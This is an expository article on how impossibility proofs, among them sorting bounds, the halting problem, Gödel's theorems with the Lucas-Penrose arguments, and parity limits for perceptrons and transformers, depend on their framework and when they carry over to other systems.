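# When a Proof That AI Cannot Do Something Holds Only Under One Definition

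## What an impossibility result states, and when it carries over

An impossibility result is a proof that no system of a defined class can do a defined task by a defined standard of success. For example, computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. They have also proved that no method that works only by comparing pairs of items can sort eight items in fewer than 16 comparisons in the worst case. Researchers have proved such results about neural networks too, and people cite them as evidence of what artificial intelligence cannot do.

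An impossibility proof applies only within its *framework*: the systems considered, the task, the standard of success and the resources allowed. The result *transfers* to a second framework when an argument connecting the two shows that it also holds there. Often there is no such argument. Research on transformers, the network design behind current language models, shows why one is needed. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys theorems that seem to contradict one another until their assumptions are compared.

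### The parts of the claim

Most impossibility results fit a single sentence: *for every system in class C that stays within resources R, there exists an input to task T on which the system fails by standard K.*

Work in distributed computing, the study of several processes that run at once and have to coordinate, showed how much depends on each of these blanks. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, collected over a hundred results, including lower bounds, which are proofs that a task needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or another resource. In an early example, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard studied two processes that share a resource only one may use at a time and communicate through one shared variable. They wanted to know how many different values that variable must be able to hold. Earlier papers had offered algorithms for problems of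 this sort without a formal model, and each paper solved a slightly different problem. That is enough for someone who only wants a working algorithm, but to prove that no algorithm works, Cremers and Hibbard had to define exactly what counts as correct behaviour and which implementations they would allow.

In Cremers and Hibbard's proof, R is a variable with two values, and C contains pairs of processes that can read the variable and write a new value back in one indivisible step. K has three conditions: the processes never use the resource together, the system keeps making progress, and neither process is treated unfairly. Cremers and Hibbard proved that every pair in C fails to meet K under some order of events.

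Changing one blank at a time changes the answer. Two values are enough without the fairness condition, and three are enough with it. If C lets a process read or write in a single step, but not both, one shared variable is never enough, even without fairness and however many values it can hold. If the task limits how often one process may overtake another that is waiting, *n* processes need a variable with at least *n* + 1 values. If the task allows unlimited overtaking, provided no process waits for ever, Lynch and her colleagues found an algorithm that uses only about *n*/2 values, while trying to prove that about *n* were needed.

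The meaning of an impossibility result also depends on the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every system there is an input on which it fails" is a much weaker statement than "there is an input on which every system fails". For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. So a proof that no program can correctly answer every question in a class of yes-or-no questions cannot identify one question that all programs get wrong. It shows that each program fails on at least one question, which can differ from program to program.

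### Sorting eight items

Sorting is a good example because the proof is short. A comparison procedure compares two items and uses the result to choose the next pair. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) describes such a procedure as a binary tree in which every comparison is a fork with two branches and every path ends at a complete ordering. Eight different items can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders, and a correct procedure needs a separate end point for each. A tree that is 15 comparisons deep has at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 end points, which is too few, while 16 comparisons allow 65,536. The general lower bound for *n* items is log₂(*n*!), rounded up to a whole number of comparisons. For eight items, log₂ 40,320 is about 15.3, so the bound is 16. This bound is exact, since a method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 never uses more than 16 comparisons for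 eight items, although ordinary merge sort can need 17.

Now suppose the eight items are digits, say 3, 1, 4, 8, 5, 9, 2, 6. Counting sort keeps ten tallies, one for each digit from 0 to 9. It reads each item once and adds one to the matching tally. Then it goes through the tallies from 0 to 9 and writes out each digit as many times as it occurred. This puts the digits in order without comparing any item with another.

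Counting sort does not break the theorem, because the theorem covers only procedures that learn about their items through comparisons, and counting sort uses the digit itself as an address. The proof's counting argument is still sound, but its premise that each step has two outcomes, as a comparison does, no longer holds. Reading a digit has ten possible outcomes, so eight readings can separate up to 10⁸ cases, far more than the 40,320 required. However, counting sort needs a tally for every possible value, which would mean 10²⁰ tallies for twenty-digit numbers.

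The standard of success matters here too. "Worst case" means that a procedure fails if it errs on even one order. A procedure that stops after 15 comparisons can be right on at most 32,768 of the 40,320 orders, or about 81 percent. If 80 percent is good enough, the counting argument no longer rules out 15 comparisons. Limiting the average number of comparisons to 15, instead of the maximum, is still not enough, because a procedure that is always correct needs at least 15.3 on average over all the orders.

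A bound on sorting is a poor guide to how many comparisons a task needs when it doesn't require the full order. Sorting 16 items takes 46 comparisons. A counting argument shows only that at least 45 are needed, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth had conjectured that 45 would be enough. Stober and Weiß ruled that out with an exhaustive computer search, so the best-known proof of a limit may not give the true limit. Finding only the seventh smallest of the 16 items takes far fewer comparisons. Earlier work had placed the number between 28 and 30, and *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) settled it by supplying a method that needs only 28. Finding the smallest item takes just 15, because each of the other 15 items has to lose a comparison.

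### Three ways for a result to transfer

The simplest way for an impossibility result to carry over is by containment. If no system in a class can do a task, then no system in any part of that class can do it. The bound of 16 comparisons therefore already covers any new comparison sort that someone invents. A limit on part of a class need not apply to the whole class, so a proof that merge sort sometimes needs 17 comparisons doesn't show that every comparison sort does.

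The same containment argument works for the other blanks. A task that is impossible with generous resources is also impossible with scarce ones. A system that fails by a lenient standard also fails by a stricter one, and a task that is impossible on a restricted set of inputs stays impossible when the set grows. Theorists therefore like to prove impossibility for the strongest systems and the easiest version of a task. A result about weak systems and a strict standard may be correct but apply to few other cases.

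The second way a result can carry over is by simulation, in which one kind of system reproduces the behaviour of another using a stated amount of resources. Suppose a proof shows that no system of the old kind can do a task. If old systems can simulate new ones within the allowed resources, then no new system can do the task either, because an old system could do it by simulating the new one. The old class has to simulate the new one for this argument to work. People often argue instead that the new system can simulate the old, but that shows only that the new system can do whatever the old one can, not that it has the same limits.

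The more steps a simulation needs, the weaker the limit that carries over. Take counting sort again, and suppose a comparison procedure may also compare an item with a fixed digit ("is this item larger than 4?"). The bound of 16 still holds, because each such question has two answers. The procedure can now imitate reading a digit, because four well-chosen questions are enough to identify one digit among ten. Any method that sorts with *k* readings therefore becomes a method with at most 4*k* comparisons, and since 4*k* must be at least 16, *k* must be at least 4. This limit on readings is weak, since counting sort makes eight.

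The third way links tasks instead of systems. A reduction is a method that turns any solution of one task into a solution of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* states that if one problem reduces to a second, and no machine can compute the first, then no machine can compute the second either. To carry an impossibility result over to a new task, the known impossible task therefore has to reduce to the new one. A reduction in the other direction shows only that the new task is no harder than an impossible one, which is also true of solvable tasks such as addition. The translation between the tasks must also stay within the time and memory the framework permits, or the limit does not carry over as it stands.

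### The halting problem

The best-known impossibility result in computing, which concerns the halting problem, is a good example of one that carries over. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

Its usual framework is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing (1936) defined in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit, so when a Turing machine cannot compute something, lack of memory or time is not the reason. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the rule table of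 any other machine as input and does what that machine would do.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a short proof that no program solves the halting problem, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a procedure H solves it. Then we can write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* would halt when given its own text. If H outputs yes, *q* enters an endless loop, and if H outputs no, *q* stops at once. When *q* is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

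This argument is not in Turing's 1936 paper, although many textbooks say it is. The machines in that paper print the digits of a number and are meant to run forever. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, and he derived from this that none can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu trace the halting argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the symbol-printing problem and the halting problem reduce to each other. To reduce halting to printing, one can change a program so that it prints a special symbol if and only if it halts. Anyone who could predict the printing could then predict the halting. The problem about infinitely many digits is strictly harder than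 both.

The halting result also applies to the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's very different definition of calculation, which has no tape or states, only rules for forming functions and applying them to one another. In *Computability and λ-definability*, Turing (1937) proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. He showed that a machine can compute every function definable in the lambda calculus, and that every function a machine can compute is "general recursive", a third definition that goes back to Jacques Herbrand and Kurt Gödel. Others had already shown that the lambda calculus can define every general recursive function, so each system can simulate the others. If a lambda expression could solve the halting problem for Turing machines, a Turing machine could solve it too, and none can. The time and memory the simulation takes don't matter, because the halting result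 sets no limit on either. A theorem about what a machine can do in a thousand steps would need a far more careful argument to carry over.

The result also covers physical computers that a Turing machine can simulate. The Church–Turing thesis is the broader claim that Turing machines can compute anything that any step-by-step method can compute. Most computer scientists accept it, but it is not a theorem, because it relates a formal definition to an informal idea.

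The proof that the halting problem is undecidable depends on allowing programs unlimited memory. It does not carry over to programs that run without outside input in a fixed memory of *b* bits, counting everything that affects their next step. Such a program can be in at most 2ᵇ different states, so if it is still running after 2ᵇ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. A larger computer can therefore decide whether it halts, given an enormous amount of time.

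A Turing machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, can solve the original halting problem by looking up the answer. The limit does not carry over to this machine because ordinary Turing machines cannot simulate the oracle. But the same self-referential argument proves a new theorem, that machines with this oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines of *their own* kind, which is a harder task than the original. Hamkins and Nenu observe that one can pose the halting problem for essentially any notion of computability and get the same answer each time.

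### Formal languages, circuits and transformers

Understanding results about language models requires a few more definitions. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of correctly balanced brackets. Recognising a language means deciding, for any string, whether it belongs to the set.

A language model takes any string so far and gives each symbol, and a special end marker, a probability of coming next. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows why this definition needs care, using the example of a coin that is fair on its first toss. After heads, it always lands heads again, and after tails, it either lands tails again or ends the sequence, with equal chances. The probabilities at each step sum to one, but the finite sequences receive only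 half of the total probability. The other half goes to an endless run of heads. Whether this counts as a language model depends on whether the definition requires sequences to end with probability one.

Theorists often compare neural networks with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling strings of every length takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each length. The basic definition doesn't require these circuits to resemble each other. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and a string of *n* ones belongs to a language exactly when program number *n* halts. No Turing machine can decide which strings belong to this language, but a circuit family can, because there is only one string of ones of each length and so only one answer to store. If program *n* halts, the circuit for length *n* checks that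 its inputs are all ones; otherwise it rejects everything. Strobl and colleagues point out more generally that even undecidable languages of this kind have circuit families of constant depth whose size grows only in proportion to *n*.

The circuit family exists, but nobody could build it, because no procedure produces the right circuit for every *n*. The halting result concerns one machine that must handle all lengths, whereas a circuit family may use a different circuit for each length, which changes the order of "for every" and "there exists". The halting limit applies again if theorists add a uniformity condition, under which a Turing machine with limited resources must be able to describe the *n*-th circuit, because a Turing machine can then simulate the whole family.

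A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each position by a list of numbers. It updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position combine information from other positions. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and in a language model it produces the probabilities for the next token. The model then adds a token to the text and runs again. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and uses them as input before it answers. A longer chain means more forward passes, but the number of layers in each pass stays the same. Theorems about a single pass therefore cover a different class of systems from theorems about a model that can write intermediate steps first.

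In their survey, Strobl and colleagues list ten ways in which the transformers defined in different theorems differ, including numerical precision, the form of attention and whether the network may change with the length of the input. Real models accept a limited number of tokens, but most of this theory allows strings of any length, because a maximum would make every language finite and erase many of the distinctions the theory studies. Strobl and colleagues defend this idealisation by arguing that the maximum keeps rising in practice and that some of the predicted failures already appear on short strings.

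A network's being "able" to do a task can mean two things. Expressivity is what a kind of network could compute if its weights were set ideally, while learnability is what a training procedure can find with a feasible amount of data and computation. Training can only find weights that exist, so a proof that no weights would do a task also rules out learning it. But if training never finds the right weights, they may still exist, and a researcher may be able to write them down by hand.

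## Gödel's theorems and the claim that machines cannot match mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what systems of mathematical axioms can prove. Since the 1950s several philosophers and scientists have argued that these theorems show human mathematicians can do something no machine can. Most specialists think the argument fails. Gödel's theorems apply to a very wide range of systems, but the conclusion about machines also needs a premise about people that the theorems do not provide.

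### The two theorems

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and check each step, so a computer can check any proof. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936: any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete.

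The seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which cover zero, counting, addition and multiplication, supply enough arithmetic for the theorem. The theorem also covers systems that are not about numbers, such as set theory, if Robinson arithmetic can be translated into them so that its theorems remain theorems. Translating one formal system into another is roughly like simulating one machine on another.

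A theory that fails any one of these conditions can be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete too, even with both operations. An inconsistent system is trivially complete because it proves everything. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom also gives a consistent and complete theory, but no mechanical procedure could recognise its axioms.

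To prove the theorem, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a system F, he could then construct a sentence G that is equivalent, provably in F, to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also verify that proof, and so prove that G is provable in F. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which makes G true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F does not disprove G either, and Rosser removed that assumption by using a different sentence.

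The second theorem concerns Con(F), a sentence of arithmetic that expresses that F is consistent. If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, it cannot prove Con(F). F can itself carry out the reasoning above, from "F is consistent" to G, so if it could prove Con(F), it could also prove G.

Gödel's second theorem also depends on how provability is defined. Rosser used an artificial notion, on which a statement is provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code number. In a consistent system, this notion and the ordinary one count exactly the same statements as provable. Yet F can prove its own "consistency" when the sentence expressing it uses Rosser's notion. The second theorem therefore needs a condition on how the sentence expresses provability, beyond picking out the right statements.

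### One unprovable sentence and the general pattern

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers, adds the principle of mathematical induction to Robinson arithmetic. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. But ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, can prove Con(PA). It can construct the set of whole numbers and show that PA's axioms are true of it, and true axioms do not lead to a contradiction. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof, which needs only a form of induction that goes beyond the whole numbers. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom also makes it provable, but that proof would not persuade anyone who doubted Con(PA).

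The stronger systems also have gaps. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic but not its own, and the pattern continues up through set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC).

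Gödel's second theorem is a *schema*, a pattern with a blank for the system: "if F meets the conditions, F cannot prove Con(F)". "PA cannot prove Con(PA)" is one *instance* of it, and that instance does not carry over to ZFC, which can prove Con(PA). The schema applies to ZFC and to every stronger system that meets the conditions, but the unprovable sentence is different for each system. So although each of these systems has a truth it cannot prove, no single truth is unprovable in all of them.

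Repeatedly adding consistency statements to a system does not escape the schema, and it can make a consistent system inconsistent. Feferman's *Penrose's Gödelian argument* gives the example of PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the extended system is also consistent, even though its extra axiom is false, because PA cannot refute that axiom. But adding the true statement that the extended system is consistent produces a contradiction, because it implies that PA is consistent, which the extra axiom denies.

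Alan Turing showed in 1939 that, by starting from PA and adding consistency statements through suitably chosen infinite stages, one can prove any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this check". Feferman later extended this to all truths of arithmetic by adding stronger statements. No mechanical procedure can choose all the right stages in advance, so the process is not a formal system and does not contradict Gödel's theorem.

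### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas turned the schema into an argument about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relied on four premises:

1. A machine with definite parts and rules corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine that models the human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
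3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence that such a machine cannot produce as true.
4. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.

He concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind.

One reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas answered that this creates a different machine with its own missing sentence. A machine that adds such sentences automatically also has one, because the instruction to add them is one more rule, and Gödel's construction applies to the enlarged set of rules. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines. Lucas replied that he only needed to beat whichever machine someone put forward as a model of the mind. He later called his argument "a schema for constructing a disproof", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

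Lucas was right that the limit recurs in every improved machine. But his conclusion follows only if the human advantage also recurs each time, which Gödel's theorem does not establish.

### Can a human see that the system is consistent?

The theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too, so a human does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and it is still the standard one. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent. But a machine that reproduced human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could be expected to tell from its rules whether it would ever contradict itself.

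Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of the machine's consistency. Putnam had suggested to him that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. He also argued that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. Even if he was right, this supports only the statement "I am consistent", and his argument requires the statement "the machine with these rules is consistent". To infer the second from the first, he would have to know that the rules describe him, and a person who is a machine might not know which machine he is.

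Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show how strong the premise is. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain check. If it were false, some number would fail, the failure could be proved in PA by calculation, and adding the hypothesis to PA as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. So the extended system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

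In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in the computer language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. So people now know that Koellner's system is consistent, but they learned it with a great deal of help from machines, not by looking at the axioms and seeing that they were safe.

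A mind that could tell whether any given formal system is consistent would have to know every truth of the form "every whole number passes this check". Statements that a particular program never halts have this form, so such a mind could solve the halting problem. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that humans can has already assumed the conclusion that machines cannot match them.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He believed the mind surpasses every machine, but did not claim that his theorems prove it.

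Koellner examines this claim in a formal system called EAT, which has axioms about arithmetic, truth and what an idealised human mind can prove. These axioms generously assume that the mind knows every truth of elementary logic, follows its knowledge to all its consequences, never proves a falsehood and knows what it knows. Gödel's either-or claim is a theorem of EAT. William Reinhardt showed that, in EAT, the mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But he also showed that EAT is compatible with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that EAT is even compatible with the mind knowing that it is *some* machine. The two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse because "there is a machine that I know I am" and "I know there is a machine that I am" use the same words in a different order.

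These results show that Lucas's conclusion does not follow even from very favourable assumptions about the mind, so a successful argument would need stronger assumptions or a different approach. They do not show that minds are machines. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but found that the argument from Gödel did nothing to support that view.

### Penrose's two versions

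The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he first argues, and most critics accept, that mathematicians do not use a procedure they can know to be *sound*, meaning that it never proves anything false. If they knew it was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, and the procedure could not prove that sentence. The remaining possibility is that they use a sound procedure but cannot know that it is sound. Penrose rejects this because the procedure would consist of axioms and rules, and he thinks mathematicians would surely recognise each one as valid.

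Chalmers objects that a program simulating a brain would not look like a list of simple axioms and rules. One can always find a system of axioms and rules that yields the same results, but its rules may be as complicated as the whole program. People could reason soundly by such a procedure without being able to check it. Feferman found many technical errors in Penrose's account of the theorems, but thought that correcting them would not affect the main argument.

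*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, I suppose that F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so the system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must also be sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But under my supposition I am equivalent to F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that F does not capture my reasoning. The argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F, but that would still be striking, because it would mean that nobody could ever discover which formal system they are.

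Chalmers thinks the fault lies in the premise "I know that I am sound". He shows, with an argument that Daryl McCullough suggested, that this premise leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a machine. Suppose a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, knows which statements it believes, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. It can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe S". If it believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it does not. The reasoner can work this out, so it can conclude that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe S, which makes S true. Since it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it comes to believe S, and its beliefs are then inconsistent. One could instead blame another assumption, such as the reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs, but Penrose's argument relies on these other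 assumptions too.

Later work has examined the newer argument in formal systems where statements about truth can apply to other statements about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument is invalid in a natural system of this kind, and that the system can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can straightforwardly formalise the argument. It also gives a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

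### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that resembles Lucas's conclusion but states the missing premise openly. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may always say "don't know". If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
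- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* on a task if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. Missing one such case is enough to fail.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties on certain tasks, one of which is checking whether a program always halts. The proof is easiest to follow for a system A that always finishes and uses no randomness. Their program, Gödel_program, works like *q* in the proof about the halting problem. It runs A on its own text, loops forever if A answers "always halts", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A can never answer "always halts", because the program would then loop forever. So A gives some other answer, and the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that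 the program always halts, but A cannot give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. Instead of running A, Gödel_program takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A examining P, and checks the record line by line. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, Gödel_program runs P on the same input and returns an output different from P's. If A is accurate, P does halt, so Gödel_program always halts too. But if there were a genuine record of A reaching this verdict about Gödel_program itself, then Gödel_program, given its own text and that record, would have to return an output different from its own. So no such record exists, and A has no chance of giving the right answer.

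Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not aim to separate human reasoning from *every* AI system. Their result depends on giving the human a premise, "A is accurate", that A cannot safely use in the same way. They allow the human's trust in A to come from proofs, tests or both, and even to be mistaken. This makes the phrase "provably correct" questionable, because someone who trusts A after it has passed many tests has shown only that the program always halts *if* A is accurate. Under a stricter definition that required a proof without that assumption, the argument would work only if someone had first proved that A is accurate.

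A second AI system could take the human's place in the proof and, by assuming that A is accurate, certify A's Gödel_program by the same reasoning. The gap is therefore between a system and any outsider, human or machine, that assumes the system is accurate. Engineers could also train a new version of A to handle that program, although Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new version would have a Gödel_program of its own. As with Con(PA), an outsider can solve each case, but a new one always follows.

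The conflict arises only if people trust A. If A is accurate but nobody assumes so, Gödel_program still always halts and A still cannot certify it. But nobody has the proof that it halts, so the theorem no longer shows that A falls below human level. The same is true if people are only 99 percent sure that A is accurate, because the definition of human-level reasoning counts only proofs, and they have only good evidence that the program halts.

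Weakening the accuracy requirement does not always remove the impossibility. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider *calibrated* systems, whose probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting, unless they always abstain. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that runs the system many times on the program's own code, to estimate whether the system answers "halts" more than half the time. If it does, the program almost always loops forever. The program almost always stops if the system answers "halts" less than half the time, and rarely stops if it does so exactly half the time. Any positive probability of answering "halts" is therefore off by more than 0.25. To stay calibrated, the system has to abstain every time, and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

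That version still requires the system to be calibrated on every program. Calibration more often means being right at the stated rate on average over many cases, and the proof does not rule that out. It also does not rule out a program checker that is correct on 99.9 percent of the programs engineers actually give it. Such a checker could wrongly answer "always halts" for its own Gödel_program and still be that accurate.

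## Parity: one task under different models of a neural network

Impossibility results about neural networks tend to be much narrower than Gödel's theorems, and a small change in the definition of the network can reverse them. A well-studied example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The string 10110 has three, so the answer is yes. Some papers ask whether the number is even instead, which doesn't change the results.

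A program that reads the string from left to right can compute parity easily with only one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. Parity is hard for some other systems because changing any single bit changes the answer, so a system that ignores even one bit will fail on some strings.

### Perceptrons

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied parity in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron in their sense has two stages. First, detectors each compute a yes-or-no function of some of the inputs. Then a single output unit multiplies each detector's result by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of *n* inputs only if at least one detector takes in all *n* of them.

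To see why, suppose that a perceptron computes parity and that no detector takes in more than *d* inputs. Reordering the bits of a string does not change its parity, so the total is on the correct side of the threshold for every ordering. The average total over all orderings is therefore on the correct side too. This average depends only on *k*, the number of 1s, and is a polynomial in *k* of degree at most *d*, because any function of *d* bits is a weighted sum of products of at most *d* bits, and the average of each product is a polynomial of that kind. As *k* goes from 0 to *n*, the correct answer alternates between no and yes, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *d* can cross it at most *d* times, so *d* must be at least *n*.

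Networks with a hidden layer of adjustable units between input and output can compute parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes one that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. It has *n* hidden units, each of which receives the whole string. The first switches on if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. Three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

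This network is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem, because its hidden units take in all *n* inputs. A network with more layers can compute parity using units with at most two inputs each. It computes the parity of each pair of bits, then the parity of each pair of results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. Because this second network has many layers between the input and the output, the theorem does not cover it.

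Rumelhart and his colleagues also showed that a network with random starting weights can learn parity. But each of their networks works for only one string length. A transformer has to use the same weights for strings of many lengths, which is harder.

### Hahn's two results

In a transformer, each attention head scores the positions in the string, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. With *hard attention*, the head takes information only from the position with the highest score. With *soft attention*, which real models use, it takes a weighted average over all positions. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved a different limit for each kind of attention.

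No hard-attention transformer can recognise parity at every length. For any such transformer, Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the bits, say a tenth, so that the output depends on only a few of the rest, however long the string is. Hahn first fixes bits that produce very high attention scores, so that the heads in the first layer ignore almost everything else, and then repeats this for each later layer. In a long enough string, some of the unfixed bits have no effect on the output, so changing one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer.

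This proof holds for any weights and any numerical precision, but it requires each head to pick one position when several tie for the highest score. A head that averaged over the tied positions could compute the proportion of 1s by giving every position the same score.

Yiding Hao and colleagues later reached the same conclusion by showing that small Boolean circuits with constant depth can simulate these transformers, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) recount in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. Theorists had known since the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity.

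Hahn's result for soft attention limits how confidently a transformer can compute parity on long strings. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, the share of a head's attention that any position receives is at most a constant divided by the string's length, *n*. Changing one bit therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by *n*. The proof assumes that the layers and weights do not grow with *n*, that the numbers representing positions stay bounded, and that every operation is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a small change in its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple. Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers, but the transformer's outputs for them become almost identical as *n* grows.

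For example, suppose the model outputs a number *s*, which it converts into a probability of "odd" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and changing one bit changes *s* by at most 4/*n*. If the model is equally confident about two strings that differ in one bit, it can at best output 2/*n* for the odd one and −2/*n* for the even one. With *n* = 10, *s* is 0.2 or −0.2, and the correct answer gets a probability of about 55 percent. With *n* = 1,000, *s* is 0.002 or −0.002, and the probability is about 50.05 percent. Replacing the 4 with 400 would restore 55 percent at *n* = 1,000, but the probability would still fall towards 50 percent on longer strings.

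A model with 50.05 percent confidence in the correct answer is still correct if the rule is to choose the more probable answer. Hahn did not rule out perfect accuracy with soft attention, and he noted that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He also said that for any maximum input length, one can build a transformer that is always right up to that length, although its size or weights must grow with the maximum.

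### Transformers that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head gives equal weight to every position. This yields *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s.
2. Each position *i* also holds the number *i*/*n*. A small network compares it with *k*/*n* and marks the position where *i* = *k*.
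3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. The difference between their results is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

For the string 10110, *k* is 3, so the network marks position 3. That position is odd, so the answer is "odd". A start marker at position 0 handles strings with no 1s.

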